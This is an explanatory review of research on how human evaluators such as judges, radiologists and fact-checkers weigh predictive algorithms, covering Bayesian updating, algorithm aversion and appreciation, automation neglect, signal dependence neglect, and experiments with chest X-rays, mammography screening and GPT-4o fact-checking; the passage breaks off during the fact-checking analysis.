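# How human decision-makers update their beliefs when a predictive algorithm is introduced

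## What changes in an evaluator's beliefs when a predictive algorithm arrives?

Courts, clinics and job centres use predictive algorithms. These procedures turn recorded facts about a person into a forecast, such as the chance that a patient has a disease or that a jobseeker will still be out of work in a year. Organisations that adopt one often leave the final decision to the person who made it before. That person, the evaluator, now also gets a forecast with each case and has to judge how informative it is.

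A judge deciding which defendants to release before trial reads each file, hears the lawyers and estimates how likely the defendant is to miss the hearing. When the court buys a risk tool that flags some defendants as "high risk", the judge has two beliefs to revise. The first is the case belief, the probability that a particular defendant will miss the hearing. The second is about how often the tool's flags are right, and for which defendants. A flag should change the case belief more if the tool is good, and what later happens to flagged defendants is evidence of how good the tool is.

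### What one prediction is worth

For the case belief, probability theory has an exact answer. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. A probability of 30% is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the evaluator's belief before the flag arrives, and the posterior is the belief after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the flag is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a judge believes that a tool flags 60% of the defendants who go on to miss their hearing and 15% of those who turn up. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. If the judge had put the risk of a missed hearing at 30%, which is odds of 0.43, multiplying by 4 gives odds of 1.71, or a probability of 63%. A colleague with the same file and the same prior,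 who believes the tool flags 40% of those who turn up, will use a ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and end at 39%. Both update correctly on the same flag, so the 24-point gap comes entirely from their different beliefs about the tool, at most one of which is right.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In natural log odds, the first judge starts at −0.85, adds 1.39 for the flag and ends at 0.54. The more doubtful colleague adds only 0.41 and ends at −0.44. On this scale, a signal of a given strength adds the same amount from any starting point, so researchers can compare movement on easy and hard cases. In percentage points, the change depends on the starting estimate. The same flag should move a judge from 5% to 17%, from 30% to 63%, but from 95% only to 99%. A missing flag is also informative, and with the better tool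 it should lower a 30% estimate to about 17%.

The Bayesian benchmark is the posterior that someone who knows how informative the signal is would reach using this arithmetic. An evaluator under-responds when their belief shifts less than the benchmark implies.

Few judges could put a number on the tool's quality, so suppose a judge gives even odds to the two descriptions above, in which the tool flags either 15% or 40% of the defendants who turn up. The average is 27.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, so a flag raises the judge's estimate that a defendant will miss the hearing from 30% to 48%. Now suppose the judge releases the flagged defendant, who turns up. The poor tool is more than twice as likely as the good one to flag such a person (40% against 15%), so the judge's confidence that the tool is the good one should fall from 50% to 27%. A flag on the next defendant with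 a 30% risk should then raise the judge's estimate only to 44%. If the first defendant had missed the hearing, the judge would have learned nothing about the tool, because it flags 60% of such people under either description.

A small change in belief is therefore not necessarily an error. The flag may be weak, or the evaluator may already be nearly certain on good grounds. Less obviously, the flag may repeat information the evaluator already has. If the tool only added up earlier missed hearings, and the judge had already read and weighed the list of them, the flag would contain nothing new and the judge's belief should not change, however accurate the tool. The formula should use the likelihood ratio for somebody who already knows what the judge knows. An evaluator who treats the prediction and their own judgment as separate evidence when the two share information commits signal dependence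 neglect, and will tend to change their belief too much.

Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, built a task in which ignoring the algorithm was sometimes right. Psychology students in Sydney classified mammograms as cancerous or normal, or judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. The experimenters told them that the algorithm's cue was correct 70% of the time. The median participant was right about 95% of the time on the easier images and about 52% on the harder ones, which is close to guessing. Such a cue has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3. Someone who is 95% sure that the dots are drifting right should therefore still be 89% sure after a cue that points left, and keep their answer. Someone who is 52% sure should drop to 32% and switch. The students did roughly this, ignoring the algorithm when the task was easy and relying on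 it when the task was hard. An observer who saw only the easy trials would have thought them stubborn. However, the students had been told the algorithm's accuracy and had some experience of their own skill at the task, which is more information than many evaluators have.

### What "slow" can mean

People who complain that evaluators are slow to adapt can mean quite different things. Sometimes they mean that an evaluator sees the prediction for a single case and hardly changes their belief about that case. An experiment with radiologists measures this kind of slowness.

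Speed can also mean how much an opinion of the algorithm shifts after each observed result. *Learning to Trust* (2026) expresses this as a learning rate, the weight given to a new result. When participants worked with an AI whose stated confidence was too high, the rate for their baseline trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. The third sense covers the slowest change, in what a court or hospital department does over months or years. That change depends on habit, workload and the example of colleagues as well as on belief.

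An evaluator can be quick to change their beliefs about individual cases but slow to change their opinion of the algorithm, or the reverse. A doctor who follows every prediction from the first morning changes their judgment of each case a lot, but may never revise their opinion of the algorithm. Another doctor barely responds to the predictions in the first week, checks how forty patients turned out, and only then starts to give the predictions real weight. The second doctor looks slow on the early cases but is probably the better learner. Long-run figures are even harder to interpret. If judges follow a risk score less in its third year than in its first, they may have learned that the score is poor, or they may have stopped looking at it.

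### Where the likelihood ratio comes from

In the arithmetic above, the judge already had a figure for the tool, 4 or 1.5. Real evaluators have to find such a figure, and several features of their work make this hard.

One difficulty is opacity, which means the evaluator doesn't know how the algorithm makes its predictions or how often they are right. This happens to a judge when the vendor keeps the formula secret and nobody has counted the tool's errors in that court. Another difficulty is limited prior information, which means the evaluator knows little about the case or the algorithm before the prediction arrives. A judge newly arrived from commercial cases may not know what share of defendants normally miss their hearings, and so has no firm starting estimate, such as 30%.

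Once the tool is in use, selective feedback makes it harder to learn about the tool, because the evaluator sees the true outcome after only some decisions. A detained defendant cannot miss the hearing, so a judge who detains everyone the tool flags will never see a false alarm. In the example above, a false alarm was the only result of a flag that taught the judge anything about the tool.

### Clinicians against formulas

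Professionals resisted statistical prediction long before it was sold as software. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the argument to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist Burgess. For each case, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable, and three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. The psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than the count did, but they predicted failure much worse and left a sizeable share of the cases undecided.

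The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book, and the formula had done at least as well as the clinician in essentially all of them. The book alarmed clinicians and prompted new studies. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl counted 136 such studies. The formula did clearly better in 64, about as well in 64, and worse in 8, even though the clinicians in most of the studies had all the formula's data and more. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formula's average advantage at about 10%, but most professionals kept using their own judgment.

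This is good evidence about what psychologists did, but rather weak evidence about what they believed. A psychologist who kept to clinical judgment might have distrusted the formula, never read the studies, or had no formula available. A 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, summarised by Liang and colleagues, came closer to testing belief. Participants had to decide from three grades whether a student had made the honours roll, and were given a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. The experimenters warned some of them that most people cannot beat 70% and that those who try do a lot worse. Most participants still departed from the rule, and scored lower as a result. They departed from it more when they got feedback.

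### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) observed that most writing on the subject still relied on anecdotes. They tested one possible cause of this aversion, that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make mistakes.

In their first study, 361 participants played the part of an admissions officer. They used facts from real applications to forecast how well each MBA student had done relative to classmates, and they knew that the admissions office had a statistical model that made the same kind of forecast. The participants were first split into four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and saw the true results, a second saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine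 their bonus for ten more students, which paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was the better bet in every condition of all five studies. In the admissions task, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' results, against 0.16 for the human forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This held even among those who had seen it outperform the human, who made up 83% of the participants who saw both. Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance algorithm aversion. In the first study, the control group rated its confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, while the group that had seen the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, hardly changed people's confidence in their own forecasts.

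Some loss of confidence in the model was justified. In a later study, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Those in the control group, who had almost no prior information, expected the model to get 61% of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 12%. Those who had watched it perform expected about 30%, which was closer to the truth but still too high. People who saw their own results also halved the number of ranks they expected to get exactly right themselves, from about 17 to about 8, when the true figure was about 2. On this measure, participants were no harsher on the model than on themselves, and they still thought it more likely to be exactly right. Their mistake was in how they bet. Among participants who expected more perfect forecasts from the model than from themselves, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those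 who had. People who were equally confident in both mostly bet on the human.

### Algorithm appreciation

Four years later Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise. The measure was weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

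A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it outright. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed from a photograph how heavy a man was. They then all read the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Half read that it came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm averaged those guesses. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, while the others gave it 0.30. People also gave more weight to the algorithm when forecasting pop chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and when guessing whom a stranger would find attractive (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers on average expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

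The two findings can both be true because the experiments measured different beliefs at different times. Logg and colleagues measured how people applied their existing opinion of algorithms to a case before seeing any results. Participants knew nothing about how the "algorithm" worked, so they were also updating under opacity. Dietvorst and colleagues measured how that opinion changes after people see errors. Their control groups, who had seen no errors, either preferred the model or were indifferent. Many later authors missed this when they cited the paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

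A second difference is what the algorithm was compared with. Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without any performance information. Among people choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Part of what looks like aversion may therefore be attachment to one's own judgment. The studies also differ in how people could respond. A person who must hand over all ten forecasts or none cannot show a moderate opinion, whereas weight on advice allows any degree of movement.

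### What later work has added

Several later experiments have tested why errors put people off algorithms. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes as humans do. Someone who assumes this has a reason to lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after the same error, because they expect only the person to have corrected the fault by next time.

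The kind of mistake also affects how much trust people lose. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman compared errors that even a novice can spot with equally large errors that are harder to notice. The blatant errors reduced trust more, and they did so in much the same way when the adviser was a person, so the effect is less specific to algorithms than the name "algorithm aversion" suggests. A person who fails on an easy case will probably fail on hard ones too, but that inference is less reliable for an algorithm. Liang and colleagues mention an image classifier that may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and the errors of such a system need not occur on the pictures that people find difficult.

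An evaluator can also decide that the algorithm has made a mistake without learning the outcome. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants sometimes barely revised a near-certain belief when a recommendation contradicted it. After these events, they revised their belief on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of these events come from people who rarely revise their beliefs at all.

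Attempts to reduce algorithm aversion have had mixed results. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) confirmed with 280 participants that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its predictions. Showing them how the model worked had no significant effect.

The most recent evidence concerns chatbots. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an answer. Reliance started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of inaccuracy. With feedback after each question, people went along with a reliably correct assistant 67% of the time and a reliably wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the wrong assistant more often (48%) than the correct one (38%). Given the two older experiments,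 one would expect people to start with a high opinion and lower it when they see errors. However, an assistant that argues its case also persuades people, which a bare risk score does not.

Two large meta-analyses have since examined how common aversion is. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion among consumers, about a fifth of a standard deviation, that varied a good deal with the setting and the study's methods. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task needs no personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Judges and doctors might well say that their own cases need personal treatment.

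People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that an algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people. To be most accurate, participants should have moved their own estimates about halfway towards the single person's and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. The same researchers also compared 70 national security professionals with 301 lay people. The professionals heavily discounted advice from either source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's.

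## How far do experts move toward a prediction on a single case?

Weight on advice measures how far a person moved toward the advice, but not whether they moved far enough. To judge that, a researcher must also know how much the advice added to what the person already knew. This is hard to find out with professionals, since nobody can list everything a radiologist has noticed in an X-ray. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, addressed this problem by asking radiologists for probabilities with and without an algorithm's predictions, then comparing the change with the Bayesian benchmark.

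### The experiment

Most of the 227 radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. For each possible finding, they moved a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

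The predictions came from CheXpert, a 2019 neural network that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each finding, using only the image. Radiologists normally also have the clinical history, including the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists X-rays alone, with the history, with the AI's predictions, or with both. Before starting, the radiologists saw figures on CheXpert's accuracy and 50 sample X-rays with its predictions, and they had to answer questions about the tool correctly. They therefore knew much more about their algorithm than a judge knows about a risk formula that is kept secret.

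Ideally, the same radiologist would read the same X-ray with and without the prediction, and the first reading would not affect the second. No single design achieves this, so the experiment used three designs.

In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice. Memory could not distort their readings, but this design could not show how one radiologist's belief about one patient changed. A second group of 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital system read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. Their readings of the same patient can be compared directly if they had forgotten the earlier predictions. They seem to have forgotten them, because their readings moved toward a prediction on screen but not toward one from a previous session. The remaining 35 radiologists read 50 patients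 without the AI and then again with it. No prediction could have influenced their unaided readings, but any change might come partly from looking at the X-ray a second time.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the accuracy of the readings by their agreement with a panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital, each with at least ten years' experience. The panel read all 324 cases with the clinical histories, and a finding counted as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50%.

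### Closer to the AI, but no more accurate

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the right patient 85% of the time. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's reading did this 88% of the time, so using both could be more accurate than using the AI alone.

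Without the AI, the radiologists' probabilities differed from its predictions by about 21 percentage points on average. Seeing the predictions reduced this distance by 18.3%, to about 17 points, but on average brought the radiologists no closer to the panel's answers. The clinical history did reduce their average distance from the panel's answers, by 4%. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI.

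This average is flat because gains and losses cancel out. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it put the probability of a finding below 20%. Predictions in the middle of the range made them less accurate, and they made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Predictions above 80% were too rare to say much about. The AI helped when radiologists had been unsure, but did harm when they had already been confident that a finding was absent.

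Caution alone does not easily explain these losses. An evaluator who knows how informative a prediction is can ignore an uninformative one, so seeing it should not make them less accurate on average. The radiologists did become less accurate, at least for predictions in the middle of the range, so they must have made some mistake, either in how they updated or in what they believed about the AI.

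### One weight for the AI, another for oneself

To describe the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues used an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980 to study how people depart from Bayes' rule. It adds a weight to each part of the sum in log odds:

log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the prediction + d × log odds of one's own belief

For a Bayesian, both weights are 1. If b is below 1, the evaluator treats the prediction as weaker evidence than it is. If d is below 1, the evaluator's earlier belief moves back toward 50% when the new evidence arrives. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d, and automation bias when b is larger. Both terms compare the two weights with each other, so an evaluator with 0.5 for both would be too unsure but would show neither.

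They estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI. Even without an AI, a radiologist may read the same X-ray a little differently on another day, so they also used other radiologists' readings of the same cases to keep this variation from distorting the weights. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, which is automation neglect.

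Applied to the earlier courtroom example, with a prior of 30% and a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4, these weights give:

0.26 × 1.39 + 0.88 × (−0.85) = −0.39

This is a probability of about 40%, compared with the Bayesian benchmark of 63%. Part of this small move does not come from the flag, because with d at 0.88, a belief of 30% rises to 32% before the flag is taken into account.

The judge's more doubtful colleague ended at almost the same figure, 39%, without any error in updating. The weights describe how far radiologists moved toward the prediction, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether they updated poorly or had a mistaken opinion of the AI. Few openly distrusted it, though, with only 16% saying in a survey at the end that they thought it was inaccurate. Overconfidence in their own readings could also lead radiologists to put a low weight on the prediction.

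### Why moving too little does no harm

A low weight on the AI cannot by itself explain why some readings got worse. The case where d is 1 shows why, because the radiologist's only error there is to give the prediction too little weight.

The follow-up decisions in the experiment imply that a typical radiologist considered a missed finding about twice as bad as a false alarm. By that weighting, follow-up is worthwhile when the probability is above about 33%. Suppose a radiologist starts at 30% and sees a prediction with a likelihood ratio of 4. With b at 0.26, their belief rises to 38% and they order a follow-up, which is the right decision because the benchmark is 63%. If the ratio were only 1.5, they would reach 32% and not order a follow-up, as they would have done without the AI, although the benchmark of 39% would justify one.

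The same reasoning holds for any starting belief and any threshold. A radiologist who under-responds moves toward the Bayesian benchmark but stops short of it. If that move crosses the threshold for follow-up, the benchmark is also past the threshold, so a Bayesian with the same information would have changed the decision too. But a radiologist who gives the prediction too much weight can overshoot the benchmark and cross a threshold that the evidence does not justify crossing.

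Agarwal and colleagues prove that under-response is harmless in this way only if d is exactly 1. When d is 0.88, a radiologist whose estimate is 32% will drift up to 34% after seeing a completely uninformative prediction, and will order a needless follow-up. But this drift is too small to explain the results. In a model they fitted with automation neglect as the only substantial error, radiologists should have become more accurate across the whole range of predictions.

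### Counting the same shadow twice

The other error is signal dependence neglect, in which radiologists treat CheXpert's prediction as independent of their own judgment. Both are based on the same X-ray, so much of what the AI detects is already part of the radiologist's judgment.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition, and that a particular shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in those who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the probability at 31%. The AI's prediction is also 31%, based on the same shadow alone. It adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 31%, just below the threshold for follow-up. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence will multiply the odds by 4 a second time and reach 64%. One who gives the AI a weight of only 0.26 will still reach 39% and order a follow-up that the evidence does not justify.

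A radiologist who ignores the overlap can even move in the wrong direction. In the experiment, the panel judged the two main findings to be present about 15% of the time, so a prediction of 30% is, on its own, evidence for the finding. But suppose a radiologist has noticed a faint patch, read the clinical history and settled on 25%, and that the AI usually gives at least 50% for X-rays with such a patch. A prediction of 30% is then low, and the radiologist should go below 25%. If they ignore the overlap, they will compare 30% with the usual 15% and go up instead. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI and 1 on their own belief, they end at about 30%, so their mistake looks like sensible agreement with the AI.

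The real readings show the same pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, even though the Bayesian benchmark probability fell.

Agarwal and colleagues tested for this error by fitting several versions of the equation. In one, radiologists responded to what the prediction would be worth on its own, ignoring its overlap with their own reading. In the others, they responded only to what the prediction added to that reading. The version that ignored the overlap fitted far better, and it produced the 0.26. A version that allowed for the overlap gave 0.53 for b and 1.02 for d. The 0.26 is therefore the weight radiologists gave to the prediction's stand-alone value. It does not mean that they moved about a quarter as far as they should have on every case. Where the prediction mostly repeated what they had already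 seen, moving by even a quarter of its stand-alone value could be too much.

The researchers also grouped the readings by the effect double counting should have on each, then checked what had happened. They measured error as the distance between the reported probability and the panel's answer, coded as 1 if the finding was present and 0 if it was absent.

| Expected effect of double counting | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI | Change for a Bayesian |
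|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, without overshooting | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Moves the right way, but may overshoot | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Radiologists improved a lot on a quarter of the readings and got slightly worse on the rest, so their average error hardly changed. A Bayesian would have improved in all three groups and reduced the average error by about 0.08, or roughly a third.

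Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and they benefited most from the AI in these cases. This counts against another possible explanation, that they fear being sued over a missed finding and so let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them. However, the comparison covered only a few updating rules, and rules designed for people who do not know how an algorithm works might fit as well.

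### How firm are these results?

The panel of specialists is the most obvious weakness. Most of these conditions have no definitive test. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only by imaging, surgery or autopsy. Where better tests exist, patients tend to get them only if a radiologist suspected something, so the results would provide little information about the patients radiologists cleared.

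The claim that the AI outperformed most radiologists depends heavily on this panel. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the average reading of the other participants as the standard, the AI was better than only 43% of radiologists if those participants had seen the clinical history, and 48% if they had not. The panel is the better choice, because a standard based on ordinary radiologists probably favours readings that reflect their habits, but the AI's lead is still uncertain. The finding that the AI did not help on average is more robust. Across six other ways of scoring the readings, its effect ranged from a very small gain to a clear loss.

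The 0.26 is also less reliable than it looks because it takes the radiologists' unaided probabilities at face value, and people who say 30% may be right more or less often than that. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after converting each unaided probability into the frequency with which the panel found the condition. The weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own belief. In the courtroom example, these weights would give 57%, only six points below the benchmark. Automation neglect almost disappears in this version, but the model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fits best. The evidence is therefore stronger for signal dependence neglect than for automation neglect, although Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis.

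CheXpert is an old algorithm, and a better one should help radiologists by making fewer mistakes. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined 140 of the same radiologists and found that they did worse when the AI's predictions were further from the truth. A better algorithm might also give fewer of the middling predictions that worsened radiologists' performance. But its predictions would still be based on the same X-ray the radiologist reads, so greater accuracy would not remove the overlap in their information.

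The radiologists might have been careless because no patient's treatment depended on these readings, but they were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays for clinical care. Agarwal and colleagues also offered randomly chosen participants the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy. Those participants moved about five points closer to the AI, compared with three for the others, but they were no more accurate. The difference in movement may be due to chance, since a joint test of all the effects of the bonus was not significant. If it is real, higher stakes make radiologists follow the AI more without improving their accuracy.

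The experiment's most important limitation as a study of learning is the lack of feedback. The instructions do not mention radiologists being told whether a reading was correct, and those who could win the bonus heard the result only after the experiment. They could compare the AI's predictions with their own impressions, but not with the panel's answers. Unsurprisingly, the Vietnamese radiologists responded to the AI about as strongly in their fourth session as in their first, at least six weeks earlier. The experiment therefore measures how experts use an algorithm they have read about but cannot check against the right answers, and it cannot show whether feedback would have improved their weights.

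### Who gains from the AI

The AI's effect also varied widely between radiologists, and about 48% of them became more accurate with it. Yu and colleagues found that neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest radiology, nor previous use of AI predicted who would benefit.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, studied all 227 radiologists and 15 findings and found two traits linked to larger gains from AI. Less accurate radiologists gained more, as did better-calibrated ones, whose confidence was closer to their real accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about half a percentage point more. That is about as large as the average gain, which took overall accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. These percentages are higher than the earlier results might suggest because most of the 15 findings were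 absent in most patients. The link with calibration makes sense, because radiologists who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to listen to the AI. But the evidence for it is fragile, because the result narrowly missed statistical significance when Martin weighted every radiologist equally and was clearly not significant with another common measure of calibration.

If many experts are bad at combining their own judgment with an AI's prediction, a hospital could instead divide the cases between the experts and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for cloudy areas in the lungs, using the AI's prediction to decide who should handle each case. In this division, the AI alone decides the cases where it is confident. Even if missing a finding is extremely harmful, radiologists are involved in only about half of the cases, and in most of those they don't see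 the AI's prediction. Compared with radiologists working alone, this division could reduce the harm from errors and save almost $5 of reading time per patient. If the radiologists were Bayesian, the best division would give many more cases to the radiologist and the AI together.

### Mammography in Sweden

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard practice. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that were found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared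 with 1.76, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Correct diagnoses were also easier to establish than in the chest X-ray experiment. Tissue samples confirmed the cancers that radiologists found, and follow-up revealed many of those they missed.

The two studies do not contradict each other, mainly because the AI was used differently in Sweden. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image, but the radiologist first looked at the image without the marks. Radiologists had instructions to call back the 1% of women with the highest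 scores for further tests, unless the alarm was obviously false. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, this procedure reduced the number of readings by 44.3%.

The 16 radiologists saw the scores and still made the decisions, so their updating must have played some part. But much of the procedure did not depend on their updating. A high score led to a second reading whatever the first radiologist thought, and the highest scores led to further tests by default. The marks may also be easier to use well than a probability, because a radiologist can look again at the marked area and judge what is there without working out how much weight to give the AI's opinion.

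Earlier studies of the same software found 87–90% of the cancers detected at screening among the tenth of examinations with a score of 10, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 9. In the interim analysis, AI-supported screening found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women. From that rate, a score of 10 should raise the probability of a screen-detected cancer to about 5%. A radiologist who gave the score a weight of 0.26 would raise their estimate to only about 1% and might well look less closely than they should, though a second radiologist would still read the images under the Swedish procedure.

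The trial compared two complete procedures, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from the second readings, the default recalls, the marks or the radiologists' response to the scores. It also didn't record what the same radiologist believed about a woman with and without the AI, which is needed to estimate b and d. The Swedish radiologists may have weighed the scores no better than the other radiologists weighed CheXpert's predictions.

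## Is a weak response due to distrust of the algorithm or to overconfidence?

Evaluators who barely move their answers toward an algorithm's prediction may underestimate the algorithm or overestimate their own judgment, and either mistake can produce the same answer.

Suppose two people are checking a statement that is equally likely to be true or false. Both search the web and find evidence that it is false. Such evidence is right 75% of the time, so on its own it should lower the probability that the statement is true to 25%, or odds of 1/3. An AI with separate information estimates an 80% probability that the statement is true, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 1/3 × 4 = 1.33, so the Bayesian benchmark is 57%, and both people should call the statement true.

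One checker weighs the search correctly but distrusts the AI, giving its prediction a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 4. This checker ends at odds of 1/3 × 2 = 0.67, or 40%. The other rates the AI correctly but is overconfident about the search, treating such evidence as right 86% of the time, which gives odds of 1/6. This checker ends at odds of 1/6 × 4 = 0.67, also 40%. Both wrongly call the statement false. An observer who knows that the search justified a probability of 25% would think both had moved less than half of the way from there to 57%.

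A checker who distrusts the AI needs evidence that it is accurate. That evidence would not help an overconfident checker, who already rates the AI correctly and needs to learn how often their own searches mislead them. An employer could instead persuade the overconfident checker to overrate the AI enough to offset their overconfidence, but they would then trust it too much whenever a search turned up nothing.

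### The fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tries to separate distrust of the algorithm from overconfidence. In an online experiment, American adults judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then set a slider to their own probability. An answer above 50% counted as "true". Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $20. They saw the right answer after each statement, unlike the radiologists reading chest X-rays.

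The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements it rated 80% likely were true. They explained this to the participants and checked that they understood.

In July 2024, 1,501 people each checked 30 statements, always seeing the AI's probability. That September, another 2,000 people each checked 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. Under one policy, participants knew only that about 65% of all the statements were true, so their answers showed what people could work out without the AI.

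The first stage measured V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI's probability is x. Someone who copies the AI will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. When x was 50%, copying the AI would have been right half the time, but participants were right 62% of the time, so they had useful information of their own. When x was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied the AI. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so participants got 73.5% of the statements right overall, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

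A Bayesian who knows how good the AI is will never do worse than the AI on average, because they can always copy it. The participants must therefore have under-responded when the AI was confident, but we cannot tell why from V(x). Suppose one person gives the AI half the weight it deserves, in log odds, and another gives their own evidence twice the weight it deserves. If they see the same evidence, they will classify every statement the same way, because only the ratio of the two weights determines which side of 50% they end up on. Only their stated probabilities will differ, with the distrustful person's too close to 50% and the overconfident person's too extreme.

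The participants' probabilities were too extreme. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false.

### Separating the two causes

To measure each error, Agarwal and colleagues first used the answers people gave without the AI's probability to estimate what probability their own information justified. Suppose that only 75% of the statements people rated at 90% in this condition were true. The information behind a 90% rating then justified a probability of only 75%.

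The researchers then estimated how people combined their own evidence with the AI's probability. Nobody checked the same statement both with and without the AI, so the researchers matched answers to evidence by rank. For statements that the AI rated at 80%, for example, they estimated how strong people's own evidence was likely to be. They assumed that people with stronger evidence for a statement always give it a higher probability, so the highest tenth of the answers must come from the tenth of cases with the strongest evidence, and so on down the scale. This produced a typical answer for each combination of own evidence and AI probability.

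Finally, they compared these answers with how often the statements were actually true. People's answers rise too steeply with the strength of their own evidence if they are overconfident, and too slowly with the AI's probability if they neglect the AI.

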